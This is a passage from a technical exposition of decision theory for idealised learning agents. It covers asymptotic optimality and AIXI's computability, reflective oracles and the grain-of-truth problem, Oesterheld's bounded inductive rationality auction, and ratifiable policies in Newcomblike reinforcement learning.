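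The weak standard can be impossible for more patient agents to meet. Suppose round k has weight γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from round t on add up to 1/t, and half of that total lies between rounds t and 2t − 1, so a test that covers half of the remaining weight lasts as long as the agent's whole past. If each exploratory action earns c less than the best action, a test from round t to round 2t puts the value at least c/4 below the best for a quarter of the first 2t rounds. The average shortfall at round 2t is then at least c/16. If the agent keeps running such tests forever, its average shortfall does not converge to zero. If it stops, it misses the reward in any environment that rewards a later test of that length.

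Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that both these impossibility results apply only to deterministic policies. Leike also considers optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall to go to zero. This allows serious mistakes to recur forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. The table lists the known results for agents that face all computable environments.

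| Standard | What must go to zero | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 | No deterministic agent meets it |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling meets it |
| Weak | The running average of the shortfall, with probability 1 | BayesExp meets it if the agent's horizon grows more slowly than the round number |

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. An effective horizon is the number of rounds that contain nearly all of the remaining weight. BayesExp normally maximises expected payoff, but explores for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough.

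Both rules add exploration because ordinary Bayesian agents explore too little. The best-known is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted payoff. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that a Bayesian agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it never discovers a better option that becomes available later.

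A bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, illustrates the drawback of the alternative. Suppose lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts future rewards by 10% a round pulls lever 1 forever. By Leike's estimate, it scores about 10 points less than the best policy over the first 1,000 rounds, while Thompson sampling scores about 500 less because it has to search for the best lever. Thompson sampling eventually finds that lever, while the Bayesian agent keeps losing 0.01 a round, so only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. But a user with only 1,000 rounds should prefer the Bayesian agent.

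### How far AIXI is from computable

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One cause is ties between actions. A program can approximate each action's value ever more closely, but if two actions are both worth exactly 0.7, the higher estimate may keep switching between them forever. The choice of action then never settles, even though either would be fine. The other cause is that Hutter's original formula for the value assumes that the environment will produce observations forever, and checking this takes more than a halting oracle.

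Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles. They replace the formula with one that works forward from each round to the next, and they accept any action whose value is within ε of the best. A program can then keep its current choice until another action is clearly ahead, which happens only finitely often. The resulting agent is limit-computable and comes within ε of maximising AIXI's expected payoff. Leike adds that the agent remains limit-computable if ε shrinks towards zero over the rounds, at any computable rate.

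An agent that copies AIXI this closely also explores as little as AIXI does. Leike therefore also replaces the exact choices in BayesExp with nearly optimal ones, and obtains a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. The theorem requires a computable sequence of tolerances εₜ that shrinks to zero slowly enough that Hₜ/(tεₜ) also goes to zero, where Hₜ is the number of rounds, counted from round t, that contain all but a share εₜ of the remaining weight. With a 1% discount and εₜ = 1/√t, for example, Hₜ is about 1,150 at round ten billion and the ratio is about 0.01.

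This is the strongest available answer to the diagonal argument. No computable environment can run Leike's agent. It also uses its extra computing power to learn, unlike the agent that consults the halting problem to choose between left and right. But the guarantee for Leike's agent has the same weakness as every standard that starts from the agent's own history.

### Irreversible mistakes

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that Leike uses for another purpose, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent's opponent might be Grim, a program that cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever, or Naive, which always cooperates.

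Against Naive, the best policy is to defect every time. An asymptotically optimal agent must learn to do this, so with probability 1 it eventually tries defecting. Naive and Grim behave identically until the agent defects, so it eventually defects against Grim too. From the next round on, it can get at most 1/4 a round. The best policy from that point also gets only 1/4, so the agent's shortfall can still go to zero. The agent is asymptotically optimal against both opponents, but against Grim it earns half a point less per round than a rival that always cooperates.

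Leike states the general dilemma in a form suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: where mistakes can be permanent, an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test every trap, because any of them might contain a reward.

If we extend dominance to embedders that insert a rival for the whole game, it gives the opposite verdict in this example. The agent that tested Grim fails, because always cooperating would have earned more. But no agent can pass against both opponents, because it must defect at some point to keep up with "always defect" against Naive, and must never defect to keep up with "always cooperate" against Grim. The loss from testing Grim therefore counts under dominance, though not under asymptotic optimality, but an agent could pass against both only if it knew in advance which opponent it faced, which no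 agent could.

The two standards agree if we exclude permanent mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if past behaviour matters less and less to what the agent can still achieve. Formally, the expected value of playing optimally from round t on may be lower after some earlier behaviour than after the best possible earlier behaviour, but the largest such difference must go to zero as t grows. A game against Grim is not recoverable for a patient agent, because the two values stay at 3/4 and 1/4.

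By Leike's theorem, an agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret in any recoverable environment, provided its weights are positive, never increase, and give it a horizon that grows more slowly than the round number. Regret means policy regret, measured against the best policy of any kind. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable computable environment. In dominance terms, its long-run average there is at least as good as that of any fixed rival that plays from the start.

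Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how the agent discounts. Suppose a machine yields 1 point a round while it works, but a mistake stops it for ten rounds of repair. An agent that discounts by 10% a round puts 65% of its remaining weight on those ten rounds, whenever the mistake happens. For this agent the environment is not recoverable, although one mistake loses only ten points. With the weights γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike suggests, the ten rounds make up about 5% of the remaining weight at round 10,000 and 0.5% at round one million. With these weights the environment is recoverable, and the theorem applies.

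The converse of the theorem is false. Leike's counterexample is an agent that pulls the worse of two levers only in rounds whose number is a power of two. Its regret is sublinear, but with geometric discounting its value in each of those rounds falls short of the optimal value by at least a fixed amount, so it is not optimal in mean.

### Reflective oracles

Leike's limit-computable agent avoids the diagonal argument only in environments less powerful than itself. When two such agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment, so the argument can apply again. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, let programs predict other programs of the same power without contradiction.

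*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes the oracle as a device that takes a randomised program, an input and a number p, and indicates whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself use the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. It also has some freedom when the program might never halt.

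That freedom keeps self-reference from causing a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed.

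We can apply this to the diagonal environment by having it query the oracle on whether the agent goes left with probability above 1/2. The environment rewards right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. The agent uses the oracle to find its best action. If the agent preferred left, the environment would reward right, and vice versa, so the only consistent outcome is that both actions are worth 1/2 and the oracle's answers are fair coin tosses. The rival that used to earn 1 can make the same query as the environment, but each query gets a new coin toss, so the two answers agree only half the time. The rival therefore earns 1/2 as well, and the agent no longer trails it.

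The oracle also solves AIXI's problem with ties. To compare two actions worth V and W, an agent can use a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V − W)/2 and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. For values of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle answers yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer randomly, but then either action will do.

Fallenstein and colleagues had proved that reflective oracles exist but did not show how to build one. Leike and colleagues found one that is limit-computable. They also proved that programs cannot use reflective oracles in general to solve the halting problem, because the oracles' random answers remove too much information.

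### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each starts with a "grain of truth", meaning that each assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find, because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others and must also be one that the others consider possible. A small class that works in the prisoner's dilemma contains strategies that cooperate until some round n, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects such an opponent does best with a strategy of the same kind. If tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, is added, the best strategy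 may lie outside the class.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use the class of all strategies that a randomised program can compute with access to one reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and a best response to any beliefs that a program with the oracle can compute. They construct a strategy in the class that serves as a prior because, for each other strategy in the class, it gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives it.

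If a known game with computable payoffs repeats forever, every player sees all past moves, and each player best-responds to this prior, then for any ε, with probability 1, play is close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium from some round on. For unknown games, the Bayesian players are replaced with Thompson samplers, which need not know that other players exist. In any computable game, the probability that each sampler's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, these Thompson samplers are limit-computable too.

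In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both choose at random with equal probability. The theorem implies that Bayesian players come close to this equilibrium if they care almost only about the current round. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, since some single action is always at least as good as any mixture. The randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer at random when both sides are worth exactly the same.

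A 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young suggests an objection to this dependence on exact ties. They proved that if small random amounts from a continuous range are added to the payoffs, players almost never learn to predict each other. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players don't randomise. If they could also predict each other, each would exploit the other's move.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also sets the missing probabilities for programs that never halt, and can thereby influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but only because one oracle coordinates all the players' beliefs. They concede that this assumption is hard to justify for people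 in general, and suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a shared culture or parts of a single mind.

Even where it applies, convergence to equilibrium is a weaker result than dominance. Two players who have each provoked the other into defecting forever are in equilibrium, each earning 1/4, since neither gains by cooperating alone. A rival that had cooperated from the start might have earned 3/4 against either of them.

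The same paper applies its method to Self-AIXI, an agent proposed in 2023 that predicts its own later behaviour, as it would another player's, instead of planning it. It takes the action that is best given that prediction. The argument that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance requires its actual policy to be among those it considers possible, and Wyeth and colleagues provide the first class of policies for which this is true. The argument also needs a technical condition about situations the agent never reaches, and nobody has yet shown that this condition holds for any class. The agent gets no evidence about such situations, and a similar lack of evidence caused LIDT's trouble with actions it never takes.

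### When to stop computing

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because this is the highest level of computability that ordinary programs can approximate. Such an agent has an "anytime algorithm", a program we can stop at any time to get a provisional answer, though it doesn't indicate when that answer has stopped changing for good.

At stage k, the algorithm that constructs the reflective oracle considers tables of answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects any table that contradicts their output so far. At stage 5, there are already 33⁵ possible tables, or about 39 million. A table that passes a million stages may be rejected at the next, when some program finally produces an output. Two players who stop the algorithm at different stages may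 end up with different tables, but the convergence theorems require them to use the same one.

An agent that must act in round t can run its approximation for only finitely many steps, say 2ᵗ, before using its current answer. The resulting agent is computable, so the diagonal argument applies to it. An environment can run the same 2ᵗ steps and reward the less likely action, and a rival that also runs them and takes that action will lead by at least 1/2 per round. Allowing more steps does not help if the number of steps is computable. So even if the limit-computable agent is optimal in every computable environment, each of its computable approximations does badly in at least one.

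That environment runs the agent's program before paying, so it has to do at least as much computation as the agent. If the agent uses 2ᵗ steps, an environment limited to t² steps can't defeat it in this way, and neither can a rival with the same limit. A criterion for agents that people could actually run therefore has to limit the rivals' computing power, or limit the rounds in which their claims to do better count against the agent.

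## Bounded inductive rationality: judging rivals only on rounds where they are tried

Dominance needs an embedder because it compares an agent with rivals that never played. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid that comparison by counting a rival's claim to do better only in rounds where the agent took the option the rival recommended. In those rounds, the reward the agent received is also the reward for following the recommendation.

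### Choices, estimates and promises

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and gives an estimate eₜ of the reward it will receive. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

The rivals, called hypotheses, have the same form. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The class of hypotheses can be infinite, for example all programs that run within a certain time limit.

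Under the basic criterion, only the current round's reward counts. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Caspar Oesterheld describes a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 days. By this criterion, the agent should still take the box.

### The two requirements

The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run:

lim sup (1/t) × [(e₁ − r₁) + … + (eₜ − rₜ)] ≤ 0  as t → ∞

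An agent can satisfy this condition alone by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses. The second requirement prevents this.

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if hₜ is greater than eₜ. A test of the hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option and lists the round as a test. The agent makes this list as it goes along, so it can't pick out the unlucky rounds afterwards. The hypothesis's record after round t is the sum of rₛ − hₛ over all tests s up to t. For every hypothesis in the class, one of two things must be true:

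- The hypothesis outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds.
- Its record, read off in the rounds where it outpromises the agent, goes to minus infinity.

So if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often, and the total by which the results fall short of the promises must keep growing. Otherwise the agent must raise its estimates to match the promises, and by the first requirement it must then earn that much. An agent that meets both requirements is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

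Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on π. In round t, the agent chooses between a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a stated amount xₜ. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. The hypothesis "take xₜ, promise xₜ" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ in all but finitely many rounds. The hypothesis "take the digit, promise 0.49" does slightly better than its promise on average, provided the agent can't predict the digits, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore average at least 0.65 in the long run, and so must its rewards. To earn that much, the agent must take the digit when xₜ is 0.3 and take xₜ when it is 0.8, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

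Simply following whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward when tested fails if the tests fall in different kinds of rounds. Suppose the options are 0.1 and 0.4 in poor rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in rich ones. One hypothesis always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and the larger number otherwise. If the agent tests the first only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Using promises corrects this, because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and no test will count against it.

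### An auction that meets them

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth in a virtual currency and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is less. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the round's reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance.

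Suppose one option always yields a reward of 0.6 and the other always yields 0.2. One hypothesis recommends the first option and accurately promises 0.6. Another recommends the second and falsely promises 0.9. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and gets an allowance of 0.1/t in round t.

| Round | Honest bid | Boastful bid | Reward | Boastful hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
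| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.2 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.6 | 0.450 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.2 | 0.208 |
| 13 | 0.600 | 0.208 | 0.6 | 0.216 |

The boastful hypothesis wins the first round and loses most of its wealth. It then saves its allowance until it can bid more than 0.6, and wins again in round 12, in round 629 and around round 34,300. Each wait after the first is about 55 times as long as the one before. In the first million rounds, the agent follows the hypothesis four times and loses 1.6 points in total. The hypothesis outpromises the agent in every round after the first, but its record falls by 0.7 with each test, so the agent is entitled to reject it.

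The general proof tracks the hypotheses' wealth. The agent's total overestimation equals the amount hypotheses have lost in auctions. Their wealth never becomes negative, so they can't lose more than they were given. If the average allowance per round shrinks to zero, so does the average overestimation. A hypothesis can outpromise the agent only when its wealth is less than its promise, since otherwise it would have bid the full promise. But its allowances add up to infinity, so if its wealth is still low in late rounds, it must have lost nearly all of what it was given in tests.

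With infinitely many hypotheses, the allowances in each round must also have a finite sum. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. This meets the proof's requirements but can be extremely slow. If the 100th hypothesis starts with nothing, it can't bid 0.5 until about round 10²¹⁷¹. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) is also permitted and shortens the wait to about 6.25 million rounds, but it gives bad hypotheses more money. After 10,000 rounds, the proof's bound on average overestimation is 0.033, compared with 0.0016 for the slower schedule. Oesterheld tells Filan that a good hypothesis needs money early, but that the more money the others get, the longer the agent follows bad advice.

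### What it costs to compute

If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the auction can run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q grows without limit but can grow almost as slowly as we like. The agent only has to run the hypotheses that have received some money, and it can add new ones very gradually.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it ran within the same limit, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it could never test this hypothesis. (The proof assumes infinitely many rounds with at least two options and an estimate below 1.) This is the diagonal argument again, but here the extra time is enough for the agent to avoid the problem without a halting oracle.

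Filan recalls that the published algorithm for logical induction takes doubly exponential time. Oesterheld attributes the difference in running time to the search for prices at which all the traders' orders balance, whereas the auction only has to find the largest of a list of numbers. But logical induction can give an untested trader a tiny stake, which hardly affects market prices, while a BRIA can test a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends. A BRIA therefore keeps making bad choices forever, though in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

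### Guaranteed and random-looking rewards

The first theorem about a BRIA's earnings concerns options with known rewards. Suppose an efficient rule identifies an option in each round that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and Lₜ is itself easy to compute. Then every BRIA that covers the efficiently computable hypotheses satisfies

lim inf (1/t) × [(r₁ − L₁) + … + (rₜ − Lₜ)] ≥ 0  as t → ∞

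This has the form of the dominance inequality, with a guaranteed amount in place of a rival's payoff. When a hypothesis recommends this option and promises Lₜ, the reward is never below Lₜ, so the agent's estimates must be at least Lₜ in all but finitely many rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the result as protection against schemes that extract money from an agent, because an agent that can always take a guaranteed amount will on average end up with at least that much.

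The second theorem replaces the guaranteed amount with an average. It assumes that the option's rewards look random with mean μₜ to anyone with the agent's computing power, meaning that the agent could not select rounds in advance that have a different average. The long-run average of rₜ − μₜ is then at least zero in the same sense. This covers the digits of π if they are as unpredictable as they seem. A companion theorem covers truly random rewards. Neither theorem requires the agent to know any probabilities, since the hypotheses supply the averages and the tests confirm them.

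### Games between such agents

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, the criterion rules out very little. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a fixed action, whatever the other player does. Each BRIA earns at least this much in the long run if its class contains the simplest hypotheses. The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern as close to it as we like.

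In the prisoner's dilemma with Leike's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3/4, mutual defection gives each 1/4, and the maximin payoff is 1/4. The proof gives a pair of BRIAs that nearly always cooperate. For example, both could estimate a payoff of 0.5 in every round and cooperate in 96% of rounds. In each of the other rounds, one agent tests an action while its opponent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets 0.25 in every test, so its record goes to minus infinity.

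The tests in this construction are rigged, because the agent never tries defecting in the 96% of rounds where the opponent cooperates and defecting would earn 1. The criterion permits this because it doesn't specify when tests should take place. It also permits a pair of agents that defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, since they average 0.255 each. This freedom means the criterion can't be used to predict which outcome the players will reach.

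Oesterheld is unsure how often cooperation would arise without such arrangements. If a BRIA plays against an exact copy of itself, both always make the same move, so a hypothesis that recommends defecting earns 1/4 when it wins, and cooperation prevails. But if hypotheses can base their choices on something that differs between the two agents, such as a pixel in a camera image, one agent can defect while the other cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Different versions of the paper therefore derive Nash equilibrium or the folk theorem from different assumptions.

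*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) approaches cooperation differently, using Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the environment. The paper reports that agents running similar algorithms can reason about each other and cooperate in ways that agents separate from their environment can't.

### Why they depart from regret

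Oesterheld and colleagues have two objections to making low external regret a requirement of rationality, one of which concerns randomisation. In a problem they call the simplified adversarial offer, one option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in that round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the certain option in a share f of rounds earns f/2 on average. With the environment's behaviour held fixed, always taking the certain option would have earned 1/2 per round, and always taking the other would have earned f. The better of these beats f/2 by at least 1/4 whatever f is, so the agent's regret per round is at least 1/4. The agent can avoid this only by tossing a coin that the environment can't foresee. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents nearly always have such a coin, but think a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend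 on it.

Their other objection still applies when the agent can randomize. As in agent simulates predictor, keeping external regret low can push an agent towards the lowest reward available. Low regret can also be uninformative. In one of their examples, both options pay 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Every agent has zero regret, including one that always takes option 2 and earns a third of what it could.

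Policy regret ranks these agents by what they earn, but it requires defining what an untried policy would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to avoid such counterfactuals.

### Where the criterion and dominance disagree

A BRIA judges a hypothesis by what actually happened when the agent followed its advice, so it doesn't need the embedder that dominance requires. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that foresees every choice, taking one box pays $1,000,000 every time. By the theorem on guaranteed rewards, a BRIA therefore learns to take one box. A hypothesis that recommends two boxes and promises $1,001,000 gets $1,000 in each test. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents' choices generally agree with evidential decision theory in such problems.

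The result changes if the predictor can't foresee the tests, for instance because it is too slow to run the auction. If the agent usually takes two boxes, the tests then refute the hypothesis that promises $1,000,000 for taking one box, and so mislead the agent as exploration misleads LIDT.

The two criteria also give different results for counterfactual mugging on the digits of π. When the digit is even, the promise "refuse and lose nothing" always holds, so a BRIA's estimate must be at least $0. If the agent pays anyway, its estimates for odd digits must also reach $10,000, because it receives that amount. Its average estimate is then too high by $50 a round, half of the $100 it loses on each even digit. An agent that always pays therefore can't be a BRIA, even though it earns far more than one that refuses.

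The table shows which criteria an agent can meet if it has suitable estimates and plays as described, except for tests that become increasingly rare. For dominance, the rivals are the agents that always make the same choice.

| Problem | Agent's usual choice | BRIA criterion | Dominance, only the action inserted | Dominance, whole program inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified adversarial offer | The certain 1/2 | Meets | Fails | Meets |
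| Newcomb's problem, all choices foreseen | One box | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Newcomb's problem, all choices foreseen | Two boxes | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Agent simulates predictor, tests unforeseen | Two boxes | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Meets | Meets | Fails |

The BRIA criterion agrees with the embedder that inserts the whole program when the environment responds to each individual choice. It agrees with the embedder that inserts only the action when the environment's response depends on what the agent would do in other rounds, or when the environment responds too slowly for a test to affect it.

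Bounded inductive rationality also needs no definition of a fair problem. In the Evil problem, where the money is never in the box the agent takes, a BRIA learns to take the shiny box for its $10, as the argmax agent does with the modified embedder. The BRIA still earns $990 a round less than the rival "always plain" on the original embedder, but no choice it can make would earn it that money.

The round-by-round version of dominance is harder for a BRIA to meet. In the auction with the honest and boastful hypotheses, a short calculation can identify every round that the boastful one will win. There are infinitely many such rounds, and a logical inductor would learn to predict the loss of 0.4 in each.

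### Ratifiable policies

Ordinary reinforcement learners face the same problem with tests. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate each action's value and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Their rewards can depend on the action they take and also on their policy, meaning their probabilities for each action. In the paper's motivating example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers treat it normally because they don't know which days those are. Once they know it drives carefully every day, they start cutting in front of it.

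Let q(a, π) be the expected reward of action a when the environment responds to policy π. In a problem with a single repeated situation, π is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability maximizes q(a, π) among the available actions.

The main theorem assumes that the probability of the learner taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable. This is because if some other action were better against the limiting policy, accurate estimates would eventually show this, and the learner would move away.

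In their version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability p faces expected rewards of

one box: 10p

two boxes: 5 + 10p

Taking two boxes is always better by 5, so "always take two boxes" is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while "always take one box" earns 10. A learner that keeps exploring can't converge to the higher-earning policy. If it stops exploring, it only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it actually takes have equal values. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including "always take one box".

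This is compatible with the result that a BRIA takes one box, because the two results assume different predictors. The predictor here responds to the learner's action probabilities, so a rare random test of one-boxing barely changes the reward. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor instead predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With perfect accuracy, the reward is 10 for one box and 5 for two, so the learner takes one box.

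Ratifiability isn't always harmful. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the traveller's policy assigns to that city. Survival is worth 10. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is both the best policy, with an expected reward of 5, and the only strongly ratifiable one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge. Bell and colleagues prove that every environment whose rewards vary continuously with the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach it. For example, a learner that takes the action that looks best except when it explores, and explores less and less often, can't settle on choosing each option with equal probability in Death in Damascus. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose moves with the same probabilities as the learner,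 where a win was worth 1 and a loss −10. The learner cycled between the three moves in longer and longer periods, so even the share of rounds spent on each move seemed not to converge. A BRIA doesn't need to converge either, since its criterion constrains average rewards and records instead of policies.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that these failures are a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. It implements an infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans for the lowest expected reward its beliefs allow.

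### Plans longer than one round

A BRIA can learn a plan if we treat the whole plan as one option, for instance when a task restarts every ten steps. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggests to Filan that hypotheses could bid on the discounted sum of future rewards, with the auction paying each winner gradually as those rewards arrive. Oesterheld hasn't analysed this in detail and sees a problem. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 steps may lose the auction at step 50 to one that bids high and acts senselessly. The hypothesis with the good plan has to lower its bid to allow for this risk, so the agent may never start the plan.

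Selling the whole plan in a single auction creates a different problem. Suppose a plan will pay 0.75 or 0.25, depending on a fair coin toss after its first step, so it is worth 0.5 at the start. If other hypotheses can force the owner to sell for slightly more than the original price, they will do so only after a good toss. The owner then gets about 0.5 after a good toss and 0.25 after a bad one, an average of 0.375, and will no longer bid 0.5 for the plan. If the owner can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that became rich early can buy long stretches of future decisions and keep better plans from being tested.
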